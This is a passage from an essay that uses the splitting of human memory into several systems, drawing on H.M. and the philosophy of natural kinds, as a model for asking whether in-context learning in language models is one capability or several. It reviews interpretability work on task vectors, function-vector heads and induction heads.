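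Whether to call this a mask depends on what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin treat the tokenizer as a background condition, but they also suggest that anything evaluators never vary should count as part of the model. If nobody ever changes the tokenizer, it is fair to say the model itself can't count the letters in ordinary words. Lewis would call this largely book-keeping, because everyone can agree about which prompts will work. But developers who want to fix the failure need to know its source, since teaching a model to count won't help if it already can.

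### Memorised answers

Memorised test answers are a common mimic, because a right answer recalled from memory looks the same as one reached by reasoning. Harding and Sharadin cite work by Emre Kıcıman and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 had largely memorised the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, which test whether a model can identify which of two variables causes the other.

Lewis's requirement of an intrinsic basis doesn't exclude this mimic, because the memorised answers are inside the model and help to cause its right answers, whereas the Hater of Styrofoam is outside the dish. On Lewis's analysis, a model that has memorised the pairs is disposed to answer those questions correctly, but it may lack the disposition to work out causes in new cases. Harding and Sharadin make a similar point about Kevin, who has memorised which vases in a collection are forgeries. An auctioneer who sells only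 vases from that collection could usefully employ him, but he can't detect forgeries in general. As with the lookup table for addition, researchers need to know whether the cause they have found would produce right answers to new questions.

New questions can expose a model that has only memorised. But evaluators may not know how different a question must be before memory stops helping, especially if the training data is secret. Even a model that has memorised a test may not have answered from memory, since it might also be able to work out the answers. Researchers could disable the components that retrieve the stored answers and see whether the model still gets the questions right. If it does, it has a second method, but it may have started using that method only after the first was disabled. Lewis describes a similar case, a glass that would lose one basis for fragility when struck and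 immediately gain another. To rule out such a switch, researchers would have to check whether the second method was already contributing before they disabled the first.

In the small transformer that learned clock arithmetic, memorised answers acted as both a mimic and a mask. Millière and Rathkopf describe how Neel Nanda and colleagues followed its training. The network memorised the sums it trained on, and later developed a circuit that could solve any sum of that kind. For a while it had both, and the memorised answers interfered with the circuit until further training removed them. During that period, they mimicked the ability to add on the old sums and partly masked it on new ones. An evaluator who saw only the scores could easily have concluded that the network had only memorised answers, when it already had a general method.

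## How memory was divided into several systems, and whether it had to be

When one score reflects two mechanisms, as it did in the network that learned clock arithmetic, researchers must decide whether they are measuring one ability or two. Psychologists faced this decision about memory, which they long treated as a single ability. Most now divide it into several, largely because of a man who lost one kind of memory and kept another. This is the best-known case of findings about the brain leading scientists to revise a construct, though philosophers disagree about how much of the revision the findings required.

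### The patient H.M.

Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. until he died in 2008, had severe epilepsy. In 1953, when he was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed part of the medial temporal lobe on each side of his brain, including much of the hippocampus. Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968), in *Further analysis of the hippocampal amnesic syndrome*, report that his major seizures fell from more than 50 a year to about one every two or three years after the operation. But he could no longer form lasting memories of new facts and events.

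His intelligence did not suffer. He scored 104 on an IQ test shortly before the operation, 112 two years after it and 118 in 1962, perhaps because he was having fewer seizures. On a memory scale that also averages 100, he scored 64. After six months in a job that included mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard displays, he couldn't describe the work or the place. Many scientists had followed Karl Lashley in thinking that memory was spread widely over the brain, so that the amount of damage mattered more than its location. This view lost ground in the 1950s, according to *A little history goes a long way*.

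Brenda Milner then found that H.M. could still learn to trace a line between the two outlines of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. According to the textbook chapter *Introduction to Memory*, he did 30 trials over three days and improved significantly, although he did not remember having done the task before. John Gabrieli and colleagues later gave him seven trials a session on three successive days, and again after a week, 15 days and nearly a year. Their data, plotted in Macmillan's *Implicit memory without explicit memory*, show that he improved from session to session without remembering the earlier ones.

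Psychologists did not divide memory straight away. *Learning to remember* explains that they first set the mirror-drawing result aside because they regarded motor memory as a special, less cognitive case. They took the result more seriously once they found that amnesic patients had kept a wide range of perceptual and cognitive skills.

The evidence from H.M. is also less clear-cut than textbooks suggest, because he did learn some facts after his operation. He could draw an accurate floor plan of the house he had moved to, and he knew that President Kennedy had been assassinated. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* argues that his success at the mirror task doesn't show that skill is independent of factual knowledge, since he received spoken instructions each time and could use them while he worked. The objection is fair against anyone who equates skill with procedural memory. But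 if he heard much the same instructions every day, they can't explain why he did better on the third day than on the first. Something other than his memory for facts must have preserved the improvement.

### What each division rests on

Psychologists call memory for facts and events declarative, because people can consciously recall what they have learned. Procedural memory covers skills and habits, which people show by performing them. Psychologists separate the two by looking for dissociations, in which brain damage impairs one ability and spares another. A single dissociation is weak evidence for two systems, because the impaired ability may be more demanding. A double dissociation, in which other patients show the opposite pattern, makes that explanation unlikely.

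Milner and colleagues compare H.M. with K.M., a patient who had lost the front part of both frontal lobes. Each saw 12 photographs of faces and, 90 seconds later, had to pick them out from 25. K.M. made only one mistake, but H.M. did badly. In another test, they sorted cards by a rule that changed without warning. K.M. kept applying old rules, whereas H.M. rarely did. Each patient failed where the other succeeded, so the results can't be explained simply by one task being harder.

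Mirror drawing provides half of a double dissociation between declarative and procedural memory, and people with damage elsewhere in the brain provide the other half. Researchers think procedural memory depends mainly on the striatum and the cerebellum, according to *Procedural Learning in Individuals with Amnestic Mild Cognitive Impairment and Alzheimer's Dementia*. People with Parkinson's disease, which impairs the striatum, can be slow to learn certain habits but still remember practising them. People can also learn to fear something without remembering the events that taught them to, or remember the events without acquiring the fear, as Michaelian notes in *Is memory a natural kind?* This kind of learning, called fear conditioning, depends on the amygdala, so memory that isn't declarative probably involves several systems.

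Psychologists also divide declarative memory into episodic memory, for events in a person's own life, and semantic memory, for general knowledge, a distinction Endel Tulving proposed in 1972. H.M. provides little support for it, because the surgery damaged his ability to form new memories of both kinds. *Impairments in Episodic-Autobiographical Memory and Emotional and Social Information Processing in CADASIL* describes a more useful patient, SP, who had an inherited disease of the brain's small blood vessels. SP gave sparse accounts of his own past but recognised famous people very well. People with semantic dementia show roughly the reverse pattern, losing the meanings of words but often remembering recent events. However, SP also had severe problems with executive functions, such as planning and control, which may have made his accounts vaguer.

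### Craver's reconstruction

Craver (2004), in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, sets out an argument that neuroscientists often rely on but rarely state. It can be paraphrased as follows:

1. Damage can disrupt declarative and procedural memory independently of each other.
2. If damage can disrupt two phenomena independently, they have distinct realizers, or underlying mechanisms.
3. So declarative and procedural memory have distinct realizers.
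4. Each instance of a natural kind has exactly one realizer. If researchers find two, there are really two kinds.
5. So declarative and procedural memory are distinct kinds of memory.

A natural kind is a grouping that reflects how the world is organised, not just how people choose to sort things. Craver calls the fourth step the principle of No Dissociable Realization. Fodor's argument was about different realizers in different cases, whereas Craver discusses two mechanisms at work in the same case, such as one person's memory.

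The second premise, that abilities have distinct realizers if they can be disrupted independently, is open to doubt. Craver cites David Plaut, who argued that damage to a single artificial neural network can disrupt two categories of memory independently. Craver uses this to show that two kinds might share one realizer, which the principle allows, but it is also a counterexample to the second premise. To show that two abilities have different mechanisms, researchers therefore need to know what the damaged parts do, as well as what damaging them disrupts.

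### Why one kind may have several mechanisms

Craver accepts the division of memory but thinks that the principle behind it would also justify conclusions we should reject. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran used similar reasoning to argue that the self is an illusion. Surrounding a circle with smaller circles can make it look up to 30 per cent bigger, but when a poker chip takes the circle's place, people reaching for it open their fingers by the right amount. A patient called DF, who had survived carbon monoxide poisoning, could not recognise shapes by sight but could post a letter through a slot. Conscious recognition and reaching seem to have separate mechanisms, and Ramachandran concluded that no single self is responsible for both.

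Craver replies that biologists count mice as one kind even though a mouse contains countless independent mechanisms. Memory is different because remembering is an activity, whereas a mouse is an entity. Anything inside a mouse is part of what makes it up. But a part belongs to the mechanism of an activity only if it helps explain that activity, and some of the parts that explain procedural memory don't help explain declarative memory. Craver thinks the self is more like a mouse. H.M. still had a self after losing one of the capacities that contribute to it. A capability such as reasoning can't be defended this way, because it is an activity of the model.

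The principle has exceptions even for activities. A surgeon can remove one kidney and leave the other working, but no one concludes that there are two kinds of blood filtering. A pile of sand with grains of ten sizes doesn't have ten kinds of mass. Two mechanisms might also produce something intelligible only when they work together, and then researchers couldn't say which two activities they had found.

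Craver therefore holds that a split also requires the mechanisms to differ in the setting in which they work and in their history. Declarative and procedural memory differ in both. People form declarative memories when they learn facts or witness events, and use them in conversation and reminiscence. They acquire skills, by contrast, through practice. Even sea slugs have procedural forms of memory, and children can learn skills before they can form lasting memories of events.

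### Whether psychology or neuroscience decides

These conditions give psychology a role, since researchers study behaviour to learn when people use an ability. In *The autonomy of psychology in the age of neuroscience*, Aizawa and Gillett (2011) go further, arguing that scientists do not, as a rule, replace one property with several whenever they discover that it has different realizers.

Their main example is normal colour vision. About 44 per cent of people have one common version of the red-sensitive pigment in the eye, and about 56 per cent have another. One absorbs light best at a wavelength of about 552 nanometres, and the other at about 557. The green-sensitive pigment also has two common versions, so if every difference in realizers made a new kind, there would be at least four kinds of normal colour vision. Other proteins in the eye would multiply the number. Ten proteins with two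 versions each would give 1,024 combinations. With so many kinds, scientists could say very little about colour vision in general.

Vision scientists still treat normal colour vision as one kind. They test for it with the Ishihara plates, on which people try to read numerals made of coloured dots. They use differences in the pigments to explain why people who pass give slightly different answers on finer tests. Differences in how fast some other proteins react have no effect on which colours people can tell apart, so theories of colour discrimination can ignore them.

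Aizawa and Gillett think scientists made the same kind of judgement about memory, though they reached a different verdict. Damage in two places can have different effects even if the tissue is the same type, as in the left and right halves of the visual cortex. If the tissue differs in type, researchers may have found two kinds of memory or two realizations of one kind, and they can't determine which from lesions alone. Psychologists divided memory partly because declarative and procedural memory differ at the psychological level, and Aizawa and Gillett point out that Craver's own remarks about what triggers each kind describe such differences.

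Craver disagrees with Aizawa and Gillett less than he appears to. He also thinks that a split requires more than distinct mechanisms, and they agree that neuroscience has a part in the decision. Craver notes that psychologists had distinguished declarative from procedural memory before H.M., and that his case seemed to remove any remaining doubt. On either account, the brain evidence strengthened a distinction that psychologists already had reason to draw.

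Scientists can also keep the original property and recognise subtypes of it, an option that Aizawa and Gillett mention in a note. This is close to what happened with memory. Psychologists revised the construct but did not eliminate it, since they still speak of memory and study its varieties together.

### Functional kinds

Whether psychologists were right to keep memory as a general category depends partly on whether a single kind can have very different mechanisms. Lawrence Shapiro and Jaegwon Kim doubted that it can. Shapiro argued that if two mechanisms differ in the properties that let them do their job, they belong to different kinds, and if they don't differ in those properties, they aren't really different mechanisms for that job.

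Weiskopf replies in *The functional unity of special science kinds* that different mechanisms can do the same job and have the same further effects. Horseshoe crabs and mammals both use lateral inhibition, in which an active cell in the eye dampens the activity of its neighbours and so sharpens edges. The crab does this with a nearly random tangle of fibres that uses histamine, whereas mammals have orderly layers of cells that use a different chemical. Both also see illusory light and dark bands at the ends of a brightness gradient, and the standard explanation, which some researchers dispute, is lateral inhibition. The rhythm that drives a lobster's digestion is a more extreme example. In one set of simulations, 452,516 versions of a three-neuron network produced a suitable rhythm.

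Weiskopf counts a functional category as a kind if it is useful in many successful models, and categories can meet this standard to different degrees. A short-term memory buffer qualifies, whether neurons hold the information by firing repeatedly or a computer holds it in electronic registers. So finding that a kind has two mechanisms is not enough reason to split it. But memory in general has to meet the same standard, and it is harder to see how it does. A model of recall needs a store and a way of searching it, while a model of a conditioned reflex needs a change in the reflex pathway. Adding a component called "memory" would not improve either model.

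### Michaelian's case against a single kind

Michaelian concludes that memory as a whole is not a natural kind. Natural kinds support inferences from some of their members to others, so if this is right, psychologists shouldn't expect to learn much about recall from studies of conditioning, and they shouldn't look for a general theory of memory.

Michaelian uses Marr's three levels to test whether two memory systems belong to the same natural kind. They do if they perform a common information-processing task, by a similar procedure, with a similar physical implementation. Episodic and semantic memory pass because both make information from the past available again, both involve encoding, storage and retrieval, and amnesia affects them in similar ways. On this view, declarative memory is therefore a natural kind, even though it has these two subtypes. Human memory and computer memory fail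 the test because their procedures and physical workings are so different.

Declarative and procedural memory also fail, mainly because, according to Michaelian, procedural memory doesn't process information. When someone learns to blink at a tone, experience changes the reflex pathway, and this change is enough to explain the blink without saying that the pathway also stores information. Declarative memory is different because people can reason with what they remember. Someone who remembers that it has been warm all week may infer that today will be warm too, and leave home without a sweater. To explain this, we have to mention what the person remembered.

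The contrast is more convincing than the appeal to simplicity. A complete account of the neurons involved might also explain why the person left the sweater at home, so having a neural explanation can't be what separates the two cases. The important difference is that a remembered fact can combine with other beliefs to influence many different actions, whereas a conditioned blink is tied to its trigger. Priming, in which an earlier encounter with a word makes it easier to identify later, doesn't fit the argument either. Michaelian accepts that priming processes information and suggests that it may not belong with procedural memory.

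One could still unify memory by defining it broadly as any internal change from experience that alters a system's later responses. Michaelian worries that very general descriptions make the claim of unity trivial. The broad definition may be useful for some purposes, but it gives no reason to expect that what is true of a conditioned blink will also be true of a childhood memory.

### How tasks, constructs and mechanisms depend on one another

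These arguments all assume that researchers can tell whether two mechanisms are of the same kind. Francken, Slors and Craver (2022) argue in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms* that this judgement depends on the same constructs that finding mechanisms is supposed to test.

Researchers studying response inhibition, the ability to hold back an action, might use two tasks. In the stop-signal task, people press a key unless a signal tells them not to. In the Simon task, people sometimes have to respond with the left hand to something on the right. But the Simon task may instead measure how people choose between responses. To find out, the researchers could check whether both tasks engage the same mechanism in the brain.

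To divide memory by its mechanisms, researchers have to decide which differences between mechanisms matter and where each mechanism ends. No two brains are identical, so every mechanism is unique if described in enough detail, while a vague enough description makes very different mechanisms look the same. Boundaries are also open to choice. An electromagnet doesn't work without electricity, but its power source could count as part of the magnet or as a background condition. Researchers usually decide by asking what is relevant to the ability they are studying, and they identify the relevant parts by comparing performance or brain activity across tasks. This makes the process circular, because they choose tasks to fit a construct, use the tasks to find mechanisms, and then use the mechanisms to revise the construct.

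H.M.'s success at mirror drawing could show psychologists something about how memory divides only once they regarded the task as a test of memory. As long as they treated motor learning as a special case, they could accept his results without changing their concept of memory.

Jacqueline Sullivan argues that neuroscientists do not coordinate their concepts and experiments well enough to be sure that they are studying the same thing. One laboratory may test spatial memory by having rats find a platform in a pool of water, while another asks people to recognise scenes. If researchers combine the results under one name, they may mistake parts of two mechanisms for a single mechanism behind one ability. Sullivan therefore doubts that neuroscience, as currently practised, is on course to discover natural kinds of cognitive abilities.

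Francken and colleagues are more optimistic. They think the circle need not be vicious, because researchers can return to it with new tasks. For example, neuroscientists had two accounts of how expectations help people make out a picture in visual noise. In one, the brain suppresses the signals it expected, and in the other it sharpens them. A further experiment, which used sounds to create expectations about what people would see, favoured sharpening. Such progress is gradual and depends as much on behavioural experiments as on the study of mechanisms. Francken and colleagues therefore reject the idea that neuroscience could reform psychology's categories from the bottom up.

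### When a split is warranted

Daniel Schacter and Endel Tulving wanted to stop psychologists from inventing a new memory system for every dissociation. They proposed that a system should handle a reasonably broad class of information, that researchers should be able to describe it at more than one level, and that it should dissociate from other systems on a wide range of tasks. Together with the arguments about H.M., their proposals suggest five conditions for dividing a construct, which could equally apply to a capability such as in-context learning:

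- Researchers can disrupt each ability while largely sparing the other, and the pattern holds across many tasks.
- The parts that explain one ability work differently from the parts that explain the other. A difference in location is not enough, as the kidneys show.
- The abilities differ in ways that researchers can describe without mentioning those parts, such as what triggers them, what they are used for or how they develop.
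- The division improves predictions, because findings about one ability often fail to hold for the other, while findings within each ability generalise.
- The division also holds on new tasks, and not only on those that first suggested it.

The division between declarative and procedural memory meets these conditions well. The case for separating episodic from semantic memory is weaker, because the two share much of their machinery and many findings about one also apply to the other. If researchers find different parts but no relevant difference in behaviour, they have probably found two mechanisms for one ability. If they find a difference in behaviour but the same parts, one mechanism may be serving two purposes. Even when all five conditions hold, researchers can keep the original name for the whole group, provided they don't assume that findings about one member apply to the rest.

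## In-context learning divided: copying, task recognition and task learning

Psychologists had reasons to separate kinds of memory before anyone knew which parts of the brain each kind used. Research on in-context learning also began with a surprising finding about behaviour. In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues found that correct labels in a prompt's examples matter less than one would expect. Suppose a prompt shows film reviews marked "positive" or "negative" at random. A model can't learn from these examples which reviews are positive, but it can infer that the task is to judge reviews. It learned to do this in training, so it often judges the next review correctly.

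Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call this task recognition. They contrast it with task learning, which is learning a link between inputs and labels that the model never saw in training, such as "blue" for good reviews and "green" for bad ones. In the three model families they tested, recognition alone gave useful accuracy, but neither larger models nor extra examples improved it. Task learning emerged in larger models and kept improving with more examples. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during training, and that stronger competition is correlated with worse in-context learning.

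Researchers can distinguish task recognition from task learning by swapping the labels in the examples. If the examples call good reviews "negative", a model that relies on recognition will still call a good review "positive", but a model that has learned the new mapping will call it "negative". Jerry Wei and colleagues reported in 2023 that only large models follow the swapped labels.

These experiments show that a model can reach the right answer in two ways, but not whether it uses different parts to do so.

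### Task vectors and function vectors

If a model recognises a task, something in its activity should represent which task it is. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, looked for this representation at the separator, the token between an input and its answer. A researcher gives the model "hot → cold, big → small, tall →" and records the residual stream at the last arrow, which is called a task vector. The researcher then gives the model "early →", with no examples, and inserts the vector at the arrow. If the model answers "late", the vector must have supplied the task, since it came from a prompt about "tall" and couldn't contain the answer for "early". *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as successful if it raises accuracy above the model's accuracy without examples and close to its accuracy with them.

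Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the task information to particular attention heads. They used more than 40 simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital. For each task, they ran the model on many prompts with correct examples and averaged each head's output. Then they shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed a consistent task, and replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts. The head's FV score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer:

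$$S_{\mathrm{FV}}(a \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here p̃ is the shuffled prompt, f(…)[y] is the probability the model assigns to the right answer y, and āᵗ is the average output of head a on task t. If the replacement raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.13, the score is 0.03. Researchers average the scores over many prompts and tasks, and call the heads with the highest averages FV heads.

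The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task. Todd and colleagues used ten heads in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and added the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent without examples, and from 39.1 to 90.8 per cent with shuffled examples. In the largest Llama 2 model, accuracy without examples rose from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer when it had ten proper examples, so they measure how much of its in-context learning the vector restores. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When continuing 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave the opposite of x 55 per cent of the time with the antonym vector and 1.5 per cent without it.

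Todd and colleagues think that a function vector triggers a procedure but doesn't carry it out. Their evidence is that the vector had much less effect when they added it in late layers, where the model has little computation left to do. This makes function vectors look like a mechanism for task recognition. Models learn about opposites and capitals in training, so the vector may only select which familiar task the model performs. A fixed vector is also the same for every input, which limits how much of a new mapping it can convey. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) cites a proof that additive task vectors are restricted to predictors of rank one, roughly those in which the input affects the output through a single number.

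### Induction heads compared with function-vector heads

Interpretability researchers now had two candidates for the mechanism of in-context learning, induction heads and FV heads. Yin and Steinhardt compared them on 45 tasks in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

They first checked whether induction heads and FV heads were different heads. In seven of the models, the top 2 per cent of heads by induction score and the top 2 per cent by FV score did not overlap, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, FV heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high by FV score. Disabling the strongest induction heads may therefore also disable some heads that help to carry the task code.

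To separate the effects of induction heads and FV heads, Yin and Steinhardt disabled each type while sparing the top 2 per cent of the other, a method they call ablation with exclusion. They scored the heads on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on the other 19, with ten examples in each prompt.

Without exclusion, disabling induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than disabling random heads did, but less than disabling FV heads. With exclusion, most of the effect of disabling induction heads disappeared, and in models with more than a billion parameters it was about as small as the effect of disabling random heads. Disabling FV heads still lowered accuracy a lot, and the gap between the two kinds of head widened as models got larger. In the 70-million-parameter model, their effects were similar.

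The results for token-loss difference were nearly the reverse. In the smallest models, removing either kind of head had little effect. In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than FV heads, although the gap narrowed as models got larger.

Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven models from the open Pythia family through training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept rising as the FV heads grew stronger. Many FV heads started out with high induction scores, which fell as their FV scores rose, but no induction head started out as an FV head. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex FV mechanism, although some FV heads never had high induction scores. Removing FV heads with little induction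 still did serious damage, which counts against the alternative explanation that FV heads combine induction with something else. Researchers could test Yin and Steinhardt's suggestion by suppressing induction heads during training and checking whether FV heads still form.

The comparison is stronger evidence about induction heads than about FV heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected the two groups differently. They chose induction heads by where the heads attend in random text, and found that removing them had little effect on larger models' accuracy on these tasks. They chose FV heads for their effect on answers to few-shot prompts, so it is less surprising that removing these heads lowered few-shot accuracy. Tests on separate tasks show that the effect is general, but not that all FV heads work in the same way.

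### A conflicting result

Crosbie and Shutova (2024) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. In one of their tasks, the label "Foo" marked letter sequences with a repeating pattern, such as X H X H, and "Bar" marked random ones. With ten examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was right 91.3 per cent of the time. When they disabled the 1 per cent of heads that most strongly showed the induction pattern, accuracy fell to 59.7 per cent, not far above chance. Disabling random heads in the same layers lowered it only to 85.9 per cent. The effect was similar but weaker in a larger model, InternLM2-20B.

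They also tested ordinary language tasks, including one in which the model had to classify sentences as subjective or not. On that task, disabling the induction heads removed 63.8 per cent of the benefit Llama got from examples, compared with 11.8 per cent when they disabled random heads.

Yin and Steinhardt attribute their disagreement with Olsson and colleagues mainly to measurement, since they measured few-shot accuracy and Olsson and colleagues measured token-loss difference. That can't explain their disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova, who also measured few-shot accuracy.

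A better explanation is that Crosbie and Shutova did not exclude FV heads from the induction heads they disabled. Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads mattered until they controlled for the overlap between the two types. A more targeted experiment by Crosbie and Shutova does not rule out this explanation. They left the heads running but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. Accuracy on the repetition task fell to 65.3 per cent, almost as low as when they disabled the heads completely. But on the letter tasks, the tokens they blocked were the labels, line breaks and colons. Todd and colleagues had found that FV heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples, which here are the labels, so blocking attention to them would also disable a head that was using them to build a task code.

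The choice of tasks may matter too. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, such as naming capitals, were familiar to the models, whereas nothing in training links "Foo" to repeated letters. Matching new cases to earlier ones could be essential for learning a task but unimportant for recognising one. Running ablation with exclusion on the "Foo" and "Bar" tasks would help settle this. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that their experiments can't show whether induction heads are the only mechanism involved.

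### Heads for recognition and heads for learning

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for separate heads behind recognition and learning. A model has an output direction for each token it can produce, and activity that points further in that direction makes the token more probable. The directions for a task's labels together span a small region of the model's activity, the task subspace. Yang and colleagues give every head two scores:

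$$\mathrm{TR} = \lVert P a \rVert, \qquad \mathrm{TL} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y' \neq y}\; a \cdot (u_{y} - u_{y'})}{\lVert P a \rVert}$$

Here, a is the head's output, P projects it onto the task subspace, u is the output direction of a label, y is the correct label and y′ is each wrong one. The recognition score (TR) measures how strongly a head promotes or suppresses the labels as a group. The learning score (TL) measures how much more the head promotes the correct label than the wrong ones.

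Suppose there are two labels, "positive" and "negative", whose directions are at right angles and have length one, and that "positive" is correct. A head that adds 3 to each label has a recognition score of the square root of 18, about 4.2, but a learning score of 0. A head that adds 1 to "positive" and subtracts 1 from "negative" has a lower recognition score, about 1.4, but a higher learning score, 2 divided by 1.4, or about 1.4.

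Yang and colleagues separately removed the top 3 per cent of task-recognition heads and of task-learning heads from Llama 3, and averaged the results over seven classification datasets. They measured accuracy and the share of answers that were valid labels for the task, whether right or wrong. Removing the recognition heads cut the share of valid labels from nearly 100 per cent to about 20 per cent, and accuracy collapsed. Removing the learning heads cut accuracy by about 30 per cent, but the share of valid labels by only about 10 per cent.

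By itself, this is a single dissociation. Removing the learning heads largely spares recognition, but removing the recognition heads ruins both measures, because an answer that isn't one of the labels can't be correct. If r is the share of answers that are valid labels and c is the share of those that are correct, then

$$\text{accuracy} = r \times c$$

If r falls to 0.2 while c stays at 0.9, accuracy is only 18 per cent, even though the model still chooses well among the labels. So c is a fairer measure of what the recognition heads contribute to learning.

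Yang and colleagues get closer to a double dissociation by changing the prompts. When they scrambled the letters of the example texts, which left nothing to learn from them, removing the learning heads hardly affected performance, but removing the recognition heads still greatly reduced it. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1", removing the recognition heads had little effect, but removing the learning heads reduced performance as much as it had with the original prompts. The second result suggests that the recognition heads are tied to particular labels. The model still has to work out that "0" and "1" are the possible answers, so other heads presumably do this.

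They also added the heads' outputs to prompts without examples, in the same way that function vectors are added. On classification tasks, the recognition heads' outputs raised accuracy to the level the model reached with examples, while the learning heads' outputs helped less. The learning heads' outputs helped more when the model had to write a positive or negative film review.

Yang and colleagues use the terms "task recognition" and "task learning" differently from Pan and colleagues, so researchers may not have located the two abilities that Pan and colleagues described. For Pan and colleagues, a model that recognises a task applies what it learned in pretraining, and can therefore classify reviews correctly even when the examples have random labels. Yang and colleagues use recognition to mean identifying which labels are possible, so a model with recognition alone would have to guess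 among them. They count choosing the right label as learning, even if the model relies on its pretraining to choose it. Their learning heads may therefore do some of what Pan and colleagues called recognition.

Under the new definition, Yang and colleagues class induction heads mostly with recognition, even though these heads copy from the prompt. The top 10 per cent of induction heads corresponded to roughly the top 20 per cent for recognition but only the top 50 per cent for learning. This makes sense if an induction head raises the probability of every label that appeared after a colon, without distinguishing the right one. Yang and colleagues say their result echoes a strong overlap between induction and FV heads in Yin and Steinhardt's work. However, Yin and Steinhardt found correlated scores but very little overlap among the top heads. That difference affects how to interpret Yang and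 colleagues' finding that removing induction heads does great harm, because many of the heads they removed also ranked high for recognition.

Kim (2025), in *Task Schema and Binding*, claims a full double dissociation in nine models between recognising a type of task, such as matching names to sports, and linking a particular name to a particular sport. Copying the output of late MLPs from one prompt to another transferred the type of task every time, while copying the whole residual stream transferred the particular link 62 per cent of the time. These success rates don't show that damage to either ability spares the other.

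### Matching by class

Gao and Gao (2026) give the most detailed account of task learning so far in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. They gave three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters up to twelve sentences in two classes, such as pleasant and unpleasant events, with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". Attention heads in the middle layers store the class of each sentence at the label that follows it. When the model reaches a new sentence, later heads attend to the labels where the same class is stored and copy them.

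These later heads, which Gao and Gao call readers, work like induction heads, except that they match the class of a sentence instead of an exact token. The standard induction score is measured on repeated random tokens, so it can miss them. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, disabling the heads with high standard scores made the model favour the right answer more strongly, because those heads were suppressing the readers. Yin and Steinhardt's result may therefore hold for heads that copy literally, but not for all heads that work by induction.

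The distinction between induction heads and FV heads also becomes less sharp. In Qwen3-4B, an Alibaba model, two heads write a code for the new sentence's class, and the readers match this code against the stored classes. Gao and Gao compare the code to a function vector. If this comparison is right, induction heads and FV heads are successive steps in one mechanism rather than rivals, at least for sorting sentences into two classes.

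Gao and Gao also measured how much a model relies on the examples and how much on what the labels mean. They ran each prompt with ordinary word labels and again with the labels swapped. For each version, they computed a margin, which is the log-probability of the label that fits the examples minus that of the other label. Half the sum of the two margins is the part that follows the examples (R), and half the difference is the part that follows the meaning of the words (P):

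$$R = \frac{m_{\text{normal}} + m_{\text{swapped}}}{2}, \qquad P = \frac{m_{\text{normal}} - m_{\text{swapped}}}{2}$$

In Qwen3-4B, the margin was 5.40 nats with normal labels and 0.35 with swapped ones. The effect of the examples (R, about 2.9) therefore only just outweighed that of the words' meaning (P, about 2.5). In models from the same family, R rose from 1.07 at 0.6 billion parameters to 3.90 at 8 billion, while P rose from 1.10 to 2.85. The larger rise in R explains why larger models follow swapped labels better. The rise in P complicates Pan and colleagues' claim that only task learning improves with size, though a margin measures confidence, not accuracy.

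The part that follows word meaning mostly bypasses the readers. Removing the MLPs outside the circuit reduced performance by 3.8 nats with meaningful labels but only 1.1 with arbitrary ones. This is fairly good evidence that a model uses different parts to follow the examples and to apply what it learned about the words in training.

### Mechanisms that change roles

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) makes it harder to assign each ability its own mechanism. Gibson, Cui and Reddy trained small transformers on sequences from Markov chains, processes in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. Transformers trained on fewer than about 94 chains memorised them and used the sequence in the prompt to recognise which chain it came from. Those trained on more chains developed a form of induction head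 that estimated the probabilities from the prompt, so they could handle chains that weren't in their training data. With up to about 7,000 chains, enough further training made them switch to memorising.

The recognition circuit averages evidence from the whole sequence into a task vector. When Gibson and colleagues copied the vector from a sequence of chain B into a run on chain A, the transformer predicted as if it were seeing chain B. Transformers can learn new chains through induction, but Gibson and colleagues found that the task-vector circuit can also handle them if the vector has enough dimensions and the training data is varied enough. Finding a task vector in a model therefore doesn't show that the model is only recognising a task it already knows.

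FV heads aren't uniform either. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, had three Pythia models infer a rule from four examples, such as labelling a pair of numbers A if they add up to more than 7. Among the heads whose contribution depended on the example labels, Wang found writers, which supported the right answer, and cancellers, which opposed it. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In one case, removing the writers lowered the margin by 0.25 nats and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing both changed almost nothing, so a researcher who disabled the whole group could easily have concluded that it did nothing.

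The heads' roles also depended on the task. One group worked against the right answer on one of the rules but supported it when the model had to give opposites, so those heads aren't permanently cancellers. Labels such as "learning head" need the same caution if researchers have tested the heads on only one kind of task.

### One word for two measures

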